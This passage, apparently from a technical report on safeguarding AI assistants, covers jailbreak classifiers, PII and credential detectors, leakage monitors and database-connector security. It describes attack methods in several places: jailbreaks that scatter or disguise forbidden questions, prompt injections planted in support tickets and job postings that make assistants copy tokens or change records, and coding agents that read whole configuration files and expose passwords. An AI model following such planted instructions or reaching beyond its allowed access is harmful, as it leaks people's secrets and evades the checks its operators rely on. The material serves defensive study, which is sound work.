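The prototype achieved this but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for practical use. Anthropic then built a version that refused less, with a much longer list of allowed subjects. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the new classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

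These figures describe two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the system that refused 44% of traffic, while the evidence for the usable system comes from automated attacks. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary published in January 2026, that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. In their illustration, a non-expert completes a step 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. The most successful participant got full detail on six questions in ten. If an attacker does equally well and gets half the detail on the rest, the average chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over *N* steps, the classifiers multiply the chance of overall success by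 (0.77/0.95)<sup>*N*</sup>. This cuts the chance by a factor of tens of thousands for 50 steps, but by only 19% for one step. The numbers are rough assumptions, but they show why classifiers that protect well against a long procedure may do little to protect a single fact, and most secrets in a staff database are single facts.

### Reading the question and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited the gap between the input and output classifiers. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless document, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the text that reached the output classifier seemed to be about food flavourings.

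Such disguises make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a difficult science test when asked normally, but 32% with one disguise and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two disguises worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and uses it as context to score the reply as it is written. The classifier can therefore recognise when "food flavourings" has a second meaning set up in the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read the replies.

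To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a stronger one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the stronger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the user sees a refusal only if the stronger classifier agrees.

### Using the model's internal activity

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations that Claude has already made. While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

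*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly published model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

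When training the probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens, because a single odd token can produce a high score. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, halfway between the two labels. To avoid this, they gave the most weight to the places where the probe's score was highest. The opening can then keep a low score, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply is still penalized heavily.

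On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming, the probe performed almost as well as the stronger classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

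| Design | Cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | User queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

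The final system is clearly cheaper to run, adding roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. The gain in security is harder to judge from so few breaches. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the last one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading the question and reply together is stronger when the three designs that do so are pooled. They had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Even this is approximate, since the questions and rewards changed between tests and one person's attempts are not independent of each other.

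Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But its reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%, so changes other than the new architecture probably account for most of the drop.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the earlier bounty for the two-stage design in the third row had not found one either, but expert attackers outside that bounty later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that nobody wins therefore gives only limited assurance against a skilled and patient attacker.

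### Newer models and wider margins

Anthropic has since released models with more dangerous abilities, and it has accepted far more false alarms to guard them. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a question, the application passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it then rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The update shows the practical advantage of starting from written rules, though a cut from such a broad block is weak evidence of how precise the classifier now is. The classifier still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

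Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The model's cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, still calls the safeguards "intentionally broad".

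### When the forbidden text comes from a database

In Anthropic's red teaming, users tried to extract forbidden knowledge that was mostly already in the model. An assistant connected to a database can also give a forbidden answer to an innocent question. A company could write a constitution that lets its HR assistant discuss leave policy and pay grades but not the health of named colleagues. Suppose an employee asks why the March rota changed. Nothing in the question would lead an input classifier to block it. The assistant then retrieves a manager's note saying that Daniel was in hospital, and the forbidden content enters the conversation after the input check has finished.

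A classifier that reads the reply can detect that it concerns Daniel's health but, as with his salary, can't determine whether the reader is allowed to know. Adding to its input that the reader is the occupational health nurse would help, though the database's permissions remain the more reliable check. Anthropic does adjust its safeguards to the user in one respect, through verification programmes that give approved organizations looser limits on biology or cybersecurity, as described in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. These permissions apply to an organization and a subject, so they are much too coarse for deciding who may read one person's file.

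Often the reply makes no sense without the retrieved records. For example, "Yes, the second condition applies to him" discloses a diagnosis only if the second condition on the retrieved form is a diagnosis. The classifier therefore needs the retrieved text as well as the question and the reply. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 and the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connectors.

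Broader coverage has a drawback for honest users. Anthropic warns that text they never typed can trigger a fallback. It also tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, since the model will otherwise keep refusing. One safety sheet about a toxin could thus stop an assistant from answering ordinary questions for the rest of a conversation. An outsider who can add text to the database could presumably cause this on purpose.

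Retrieved text also increases the compute needed for classification. In a sample of Claude conversations from the 2025 study, the average input was already about 19,300 tokens long and the average output about 600, so a separate classifier processes mostly input. A probe largely avoids this extra compute because the model has to process the retrieved text anyway.

There is little evidence on how well guard models judge retrieved content. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and say that other settings remain an open question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test, and examines whether harmless retrieved documents change a guard model's verdict. It covers three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and two open OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone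 and then with five related Wikipedia passages. Each guard also judged about 54,000 replies to those questions, with and without the passages.

The passages changed about 11% of verdicts on questions and 8% of verdicts on replies, although the material being judged was the same. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% went from right to wrong, as did 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 changed verdicts on replies. A single passage caused much of the effect, and randomly chosen passages had a similar effect. With harmless questions, most of the changes corrected false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopedic text makes guards more likely to answer "safe", whatever the question.

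A guard needs the retrieved text to understand the reply, but becomes less reliable when given it. Two simple remedies helped only a little. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced the rate of changes by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were errors. That instruction also would not work in a company assistant, where the guard has to read the documents to know what the reply reveals.

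The Wikipedia passages were harmless by design, and the guards were checking for general harms such as help with crime. The experiment therefore measured how retrieved text interferes with a guard's classifications. It did not measure how often a guard would miss a colleague's diagnosis in a retrieved record, or wrongly withhold it from the nurse who needs it.

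## Finding personal data and credentials in replies: Presidio and a 2026 experiment

Many of the private details in a company's records, such as card numbers, email addresses and access keys, follow set formats, so software can search a reply for them without working out what the reply is about. The validator can then remove a single item and leave the rest of the reply unchanged.

Presidio is an open-source toolkit for this purpose. Microsoft developed it, and a project called Data Privacy Stack now publishes it. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has used it at companies that strictly control which data they share with language models, but warns that it is not foolproof.

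### How Presidio examines a reply

Presidio runs a set of recognizers that each look for particular kinds of item. Some use a regular expression, which is a description of a text pattern such as "nine digits in a row". Each match has a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one of Microsoft's examples, a recognizer for numbers is given the text "I live in 510 Broad st." and returns the position of "510" with a score of 0.5.

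Names and places follow no such pattern, so Presidio finds them with a named-entity model, which has been trained on labelled sentences to mark the words that refer to people, places and organizations. Such a model can label "May" as a person in "ask May about payroll" and as a month in "leave resets in May", though it makes mistakes.

Microsoft's documentation describes two further tests that developers can attach to a pattern. A validation rule, such as a checksum, confirms or rejects a match. Context words raise the score of a nearby match, so nine digits beside the word "passport" score higher than nine digits alone. Presidio then drops every match below a minimum score. The default minimum is 0, so a company that leaves it unchanged receives even the weakest matches.

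Suppose an employee asks the HR assistant about a colleague's trip, and the model replies: "Daniel Reed, passport 533401892, was off sick in March. His hotel went on card 4111 1111 1111 1111, claim reference 4111 1111 1111 1112." Presidio follows the steps below, but the scores are invented.

| Text | Found by | First score | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Reed | Named-entity model | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
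| 533401892 | Nine-digit pattern | 0.10 | "passport" is nearby | 0.45 |
| off sick | Nothing | – | – | – |
| March | Date recognizer | 0.60 | None | 0.60 |
| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Card pattern | 0.30 | Passes the checksum | 1.00 |
| 4111 1111 1111 1112 | Card pattern | 0.30 | Fails the checksum | 0 |

If the application replaces everything that scores at least 0.4, the employee reads: "[NAME], passport [PASSPORT], was off sick in [DATE]. His hotel went on card [CARD], claim reference 4111 1111 1111 1112."

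The passport and card numbers are gone, but the reply still discloses that Daniel was ill. Illness has no fixed format for a pattern to match, and removing his name hides nothing from someone who asked about him. The validator also removed a month unnecessarily. This is a known problem with Presidio's date recognizer, which matches dates of every kind. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that only 51% of the items Presidio flagged as dates of birth in 1,124 test queries were correct.

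### What a checksum adds

Card numbers contain a check digit that lets software detect typing errors. The Luhn test starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For the card in the example, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, for a total of 30. The claim reference has a total of 31, so it fails the test.

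For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits makes the checksum total a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. If an assistant quotes 5,000 random 16-digit order numbers a day, a pattern that accepts any 16 digits raises 5,000 false alarms, and the checksum cuts them to about 500. International bank account numbers have a stronger check that only about one in 97 random candidates passes. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so a validator has to rely on context words.

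Checksum validation can also miss a real leak. If the model miscopies one digit of a card number, the number fails the test and the validator lets it through with 15 correct digits. A reader who knows that one digit is wrong can use the checksum to narrow the true number to 16 candidates. The checksum also can't test a partly masked number, such as "ending in 4327".

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Hsu and Berlin of Cisco describe a detector that relies on context instead of checksums. It flags "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" although the number fails the Luhn test. It should ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 in a sentence that calls it an order number, even though that number passes the test. Hsu and Berlin leave checksums to a later step, partly because the rules differ between countries and change over time.

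### Removing what the detector finds

A placeholder such as [CARD] shows the reader what kind of item is missing. Masking keeps part of the item, usually the last four digits of a card, so that a customer can tell which card the reply refers to. Hashing replaces the item with a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, which lets analysts count how often a customer appears without seeing the name. Hashing protects short items such as phone numbers only weakly, because anyone who knows the method can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

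Reversible replacement suits text that has to pass through an outside model. Microsoft gives the example of a Social Security number replaced with "TOKEN-ABCD-EFGH". A company that keeps the linking key can turn the token back into the number. An HR application could send tokens to the model and restore the real values just before an authorized employee reads the reply. The model never receives the number, so it can't leak it, but it also can't answer questions about the number itself.

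Blocking the whole reply makes sense when the remaining text would still be harmful, as in Daniel's case. The choice usually depends on the type of item, so a detector that finds an item but mislabels it can still cause a leak. Hsu and Berlin describe a French driving licence number that another detector labelled as an IP address. A company that blocks licence numbers but only logs IP addresses would have let the licence number through.

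### How well current detectors work

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. The records contain 51 types of personal data, and the most sensitive group includes religion, health, criminal offences and dates of birth. The F1 score combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged items that are in fact personal data, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

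| Detector | Type | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a named-entity model | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Small open model | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Open model for personal data | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.64 | 77% |

Presidio found 23% of items written out in full, but only 2% of partial ones such as initials or the last digits of a number. Claude found 84% of the partial items. The general models also performed best in every language. Newer models would probably do better, though running one on every reply is expensive.

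Presidio did poorly in the comparison, finding almost nothing for many of the 51 types. A company can add recognizers for its own staff numbers or claim references, but it can't write a pattern for religion. The general models may also have found sensitive data easily because artificial records tend to state a person's faith or illness plainly. Vats and colleagues add that much of the Privacy Filter's recall in this group came from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and that it had trouble detecting religion.

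Presidio did no better on *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten public datasets. Its F1 of 0.14, scored on exact matches of both text and type, was the highest among the general-purpose systems. It has a recognizer for card numbers but found none of the 23, possibly because invented card numbers often fail the Luhn test and Presidio would reject them. A card number that Hsu and Berlin quote from another artificial dataset fails this test.

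The Cisco study is more informative about false alarms. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets according to one set of written definitions, then trained a small model on them. They set each detector's threshold so that, for each type of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The table shows recall at that setting on AI4Privacy, an artificial dataset in eight languages. A dash means the study made no comparison.

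| Type of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Passport number | 96.7% | – | 82.5% | – |
| Social Security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | – | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

Email addresses are easy to detect because the format alone identifies them. For most other types, the detector has to use the surrounding words, so its accuracy depends on the language. On card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels agreed on, Cisco's detector had a recall of 97% to 100% in six European languages but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's had a recall of 54% to 88% in the European languages, 41% in Hindi and 51% in Telugu.

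These figures depend heavily on what counts as personal data. With the dataset's original labels, Cisco's recall on Social Security numbers falls from 92.3% to 23.7%, although the detector's output is the same. In the original labels, for example, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is marked as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests one. When Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of such disagreements, the models chose the new labels about 70% of the time, so the original labels were probably right in some cases.

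Detectors also do better when the test data resembles their training data. NVIDIA's detector found 49% of the Social Security numbers in AI4Privacy but 98% of those in NVIDIA's own dataset, part of which it had trained on. A company should therefore test a detector on its own records. The company may need few labelled examples to train a better one. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets in 14 languages, found that an older and smaller model outperformed OpenAI's detector after training on about 500 artificial English examples, or about 1,000 medical ones.

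The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately, so a million replies a day could still produce up to 12,000 false alarms across Cisco's 12 types. Hsu and Berlin suggest using their detector to scan all traffic first and sending only the flagged texts to a model that costs more to run. The detector takes about 20 milliseconds per text on one graphics processor.

### Whether this reader may see the record

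Like Daniel's salary, a patient's test result looks the same to a detector whoever is reading it.

Suppose a clinic's assistant sends out 10,000 test results a month and ten go to the wrong person. A filter that detects test results perfectly could either block them all, withholding 9,990 from patients who are entitled to them, or pass them all and leak ten. A better model or a different threshold wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show whether the recipient is entitled to the result.

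The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the underlying idea contextual integrity in a 2004 article. A disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. A patient expects a doctor to send a test result to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *MuPPET* (2026) is a benchmark of how well assistants follow these norms in conversations with several people.

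Hsu and Berlin designed their detector to find every identifier and let the application decide which ones matter. OpenAI's Privacy Filter makes part of that decision itself by flagging private phone numbers but not those of organizations, regardless of who reads the reply.

If the application gives the validator the identities of the user and the person whose record the model used, a simple rule can restrict a medical test result to the patient and their care team. More elaborate checks can follow an agent's sequence of tool calls, though *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that these can be costly or tied to one company's software. Neither approach stops a user from working out a colleague's salary from several totals they are allowed to see.

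### Passwords that leak by accident

Passwords and access keys are a simpler case because an assistant almost never has a good reason to show one to any reader. Many keys also begin with a fixed series of characters that a pattern can match. It is harder to find every place where a connected model might put one.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes leaks that involved no attacker. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, which exposed HR access tokens and passwords for production systems.

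The case appears to come from NordLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in publicizing such incidents. NordLayer sells AI Scout, a tool that shows employers which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*).

A check on the returned data could have replaced the passwords with placeholders before the model read the file. Giving the assistant access to only the one setting it needed would have been even safer.

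Other accidental leaks don't pass through the reply. Claude Code lets a developer approve an action and choose not to be asked again, and it saves the approval in a settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public code repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of the code, shared settings and saved chats.

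Coding agents have also posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations to public GitHub pages, including some that showed billing records (Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). A text detector would miss such records unless it first extracted the text from the images.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, counted 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. A secret appeared in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the difference, since developers decide what to publish.

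### Detecting theft before the model writes

Pattern matching offers little protection against an attacker who has the model disguise a password. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested three monitors against such theft in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. One examines the model's internal activity, one looks for planted credentials, and one keeps a running total of leakage over a conversation.

The experiment used four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All are small and old by late 2026 standards. The attacks came from four public collections of prompt injections, plus a separate set of disguises such as encodings, paraphrases and reversed text. The experiment measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, including legitimate requests to use tools.

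The monitor of internal activity is a probe, like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, but it runs before the model writes its first word. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the password and the attacker's request. The password usually comes before the request, so the activations there don't reflect the request, because in these models the activations at each token reflect only the text up to that point.

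Chauhan and Revankar first recorded average activations on 500 harmless prompts. For a new prompt, the monitor measures how far each layer is from that average:

*d* = √( Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*)² / *s<sub>i</sub>*² )

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is one activation, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is its average over harmless examples and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its usual spread. Dividing by the spread stops activations that always vary a lot from dominating the total. A small neural network then takes the distances computed for the last quarter of the layers and outputs a classification.

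On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The figure was 73% for an exact text search of the reply and 85% for Llama Guard. The probe wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the text search and 18% for Llama Guard. It also remained accurate when the attacker asked for an encoded password, because it runs before the model encodes anything.

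Chauhan and Revankar warn against using these results to predict performance in real products. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they call for independent replication because scores this high can come from overlap between training and test data. A probe could also score well by recognizing the style of attack prompts rather than detecting use of the password. They tried to limit this by separating attack templates where possible, and tested whether changing the most important layers changed the model's output. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

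### Planted credentials

The canaries in the experiment are fake passwords and keys placed in the text the model can read. They work only if an attacker can't tell them from real ones, so Chauhan and Revankar generated them from statistics on which characters tend to follow each other in real credentials. They added random noise to the statistics to limit how much a canary could reveal about any one real key.

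If the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and an attacker steals one at random, the chance of detection is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With one real key, four canaries and a *β* of 1%, the chance is about 79%. It falls to zero if a label beside the real key gives it away. A safer arrangement, which the prototype partly follows, is to keep the real credentials in a separate store that only the tool software reads. If the model never sees a real key, any key it reveals is fake.

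Canaries rarely cause false alarms because nobody has a legitimate use for them. Searching replies for canaries caught only 30% of the single-turn attacks, but raised no false alarms.

Canaries can also expose leaks that no check on the reply would find. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing canary credentials and web addresses to AI services. According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), outsiders later visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers and of companies reading customers' prompts without authorization.

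A related method hides an identifier in a document's text, for instance with invisible characters. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) could still read every identifier after ordinary copying and clean-up. Their strongest version survived 97% of deliberate removal attempts, and a cryptographic check ruled out false alarms in their tests. However, the method works only if the AI service that receives the document checks for the identifier.

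### A secret released in pieces

Checks that examine one reply at a time miss a secret released in pieces across several replies. For example, an access key that leaks one character at a time never matches a pattern for the whole key. Glukhov and colleagues addressed this problem by capping total leakage.

Personal data can add up in the same way. A job title, a department and a home town may each describe many people but together identify one. *CAMP* (2026) lists Presidio among the tools that process each turn separately, and proposes a method that takes the whole conversation into account.

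Chauhan and Revankar's third monitor estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret and adds up the estimates. It compares the reply with the real secret and 16 decoys, and a trained model assigns a probability *p* to the real one. The estimate, in bits, is log<sub>2</sub>(17*p*). If the reply reveals nothing about the secret, *p* is 1/17 and the estimate is zero. If *p* is 0.2, the estimate is about 1.8 bits, and six such replies exceed a budget of 10 bits. The monitor starts removing suspicious words at 90% of the budget and blocks the reply at 100%.

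They tested this on 50 artificial 20-turn conversations. In each one, four to eight turns leaked a little of the secret. The budget was 10 bits.

| Monitor | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Exact text search | 0% |
| Canaries | 6% |
| Llama Guard, one turn at a time | 12% |
| Running total | 90% |

The running total caused no false blocks and intervened at turn nine on average, after some of the secret had already leaked. With only 50 conversations, a 90% detection rate is compatible with a true rate between about 78% and 97%. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the conversations themselves and call the result preliminary.

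The estimate can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> 17, or about 4.1 bits per reply, even if the reply contains the entire key. The monitor therefore needs at least three replies to reach its 10-bit budget and can't stop a theft that takes only one or two. The conversations it missed leaked early and ended before the total was high enough. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the application keeps a running total for each user across conversations. The budget also doesn't guarantee that at most 10 bits escape, because the method tends to underestimate leakage.

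Chauhan and Revankar also combined the monitors and tested them on the single-turn attacks.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the input | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on the reply | 55% | 8% |
| Canaries and running total, without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three monitors | 94% | 1.8% |

The full system added 16 milliseconds per request. It raises an alarm if any one monitor does, so it catches more attacks than the probe alone but also flags slightly more harmless prompts.

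All these tests looked for credentials in the text the model writes for a reader. The prototype does not inspect the arguments of tool calls, where agents often use credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this a "severe structural blind spot" and recommend applying the canary search and the running total to each tool call before the application sends it.

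## Queries to an SQL database: the Supabase connector

When an assistant works with company records, many of its tool calls are database queries. A query can write as well as read, so it can copy private data to a place where an outsider will find it, even if the assistant's reply doesn't mention the copying. The security firm General Analysis demonstrated such a theft in 2025, using a connector made by Supabase, a company that hosts databases.

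### From a question to a query

Most business databases accept queries in SQL, a language for describing which rows and columns to fetch. If employee number 214 asks the HR assistant how much leave she has left, the model might write:

`SELECT days_left FROM leave_balances WHERE staff_id = 214`

SELECT introduces the columns, FROM the table, and WHERE the condition a row must meet. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes them, and DELETE removes them.

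To write an SQL query, the model has to know the names of the tables and columns. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how LangChain, a popular programming library, handled the task at the time. It sent the model the question, the names, and a form with blank fields for the query, its result and the answer. It stopped the model once the query was complete, because the model would otherwise have made up a result. LangChain then ran the query, added the resulting rows to the form and had the model write the answer. A more flexible version could run several queries before answering.

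With the Model Context Protocol, the application sends the query as text in a tool call to the connector's server, a separate program that logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the rows as text. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes the protocol as a common format for these exchanges, so developers do not have to build a different link for each data source. The format does not make queries safe, and Supabase offers a tool that runs raw SQL, so the limits have to come from the account's permissions and the connector's settings.

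### Attacks on early database chatbots

Pedro and colleagues built a chatbot for a job site and gave it an account that could read and change every table. They tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each. Six succeeded every time. The seventh, which planted a false answer, always worked against the simple chatbot but only 60% of the time against the version that could run several queries.

With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot ran whatever query the user asked for, even one that deleted a table. Adding rules to the prompt did not prevent this, because users could get the model to ignore them. Two of the attacks used text in a job posting, which the chatbot read while helping a user other than the attacker.

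They then tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million customer reviews.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Account that can only read | Four that deleted or changed records | Negligible |
| Rewriting the query | Two that read other people's records | 1.9 milliseconds |
| Loading the user's own data in advance | The same two | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Second model that checks the results | Two planted in stored text | 350–510 milliseconds |

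Rewriting replaces a table's name with a subquery that returns only the current user's rows. A request for every email address in the user table then returns only the user's own. Loading the user's data in advance gives the same protection by removing the need for a query, but it becomes expensive when the user has many records.

No single defence stopped all seven attacks, but the four together did. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defences, and all the models date from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the defences would withstand someone trying to get around them. It does show that protecting a database against writes requires different controls from protecting it against reads.

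### The support ticket

General Analysis set up a customer support system in a Supabase database. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes its account of the theft, which went as follows:

1. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions for a developer's AI assistant.
2. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.
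3. The assistant fetches the tickets through the connector, so the instructions enter its input.
4. It reads a private table of integration tokens, which are keys for connecting to other services.
5. It adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, where the outsider can read them.

The assistant could do all this because the connector used an administrative account with access to every row. Willison observes that this one connector met all three conditions for data theft, whereas most such attacks depend on a user combining several connectors.

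Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that the attack was possible in this setup. It also says no customer had reported a leak through the connector, so the case is a demonstration rather than a known breach.

A validator that read only the chat reply would have had little evidence of the attack, because the developer asked for a list of tickets and an accurate list would have been harmless. Pedro and colleagues had already shown this in 2023 with a chatbot that followed an instruction in a job posting, changed another user's email address and then answered the original question normally. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the answer sometimes revealed the attack, but only after the address had changed. Checking the reply can therefore expose some thefts of this kind, but too late to prevent them.

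If the developer had listed the tickets again, the stolen tokens would have appeared among the messages, and a search for access keys could have found them, but the outsider might have read them first. A filter on web addresses would also have missed the theft, because the tokens only moved from one table to another in a database the assistant was allowed to use.

Even searching each query for secrets might not be enough. A single SQL command can copy rows from one table to another without the copied values appearing in the query or the model's input. To catch this, a check has to consider which tables the command reads and writes.

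### Read-only access

A read-only account would have blocked the last step of the demonstration, because the assistant could not have added a message to the ticket. The assistant could still have read the tokens, and another tool, such as one that fetches web pages, might have sent them to an attacker. Supabase recommends read-only mode by default, but a user who omits the setting from the connector's address gets a connector that can write to the database.

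The restriction also works only if it is properly enforced. Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which the database rejects changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the connector accepted several commands at once, so one command could end the transaction and later ones could write to the database.

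A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the connector's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but left the downloadable package unpatched. People were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week in August 2025.

Supabase's read-only mode uses a database account without write permission, which is safer because ending a transaction does not give the account new rights. Datadog Security Labs recommend such an account and a method that accepts only one command per query. They also found that a user could change a setting on a shared connection and make other people's queries fail. The repaired connector prevents this by closing the connection after each query.

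### Whose permissions apply

Row-level security rules limit which rows of a table an account may see. If customers may see only their own tickets, a customer's query for all tickets returns only that customer's. The administrative account in the demonstration was exempt from such rules.

Pomerium, which sells access controls for connectors, describes this in *When AI Has Root* as bypassing row-level security. Supabase disputes the word "bypass", since the database still enforces its rules, but acknowledges that the connector ran with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement over wording doesn't change the outcome for the owner of the tokens.

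Applying the developer's permissions would have helped only if the developer had no access to the tokens. Applying the customer's permissions would have stopped the theft, because a customer could not read the table containing the tokens. The difficulty is that the assistant was working for the developer while following the customer's instructions.

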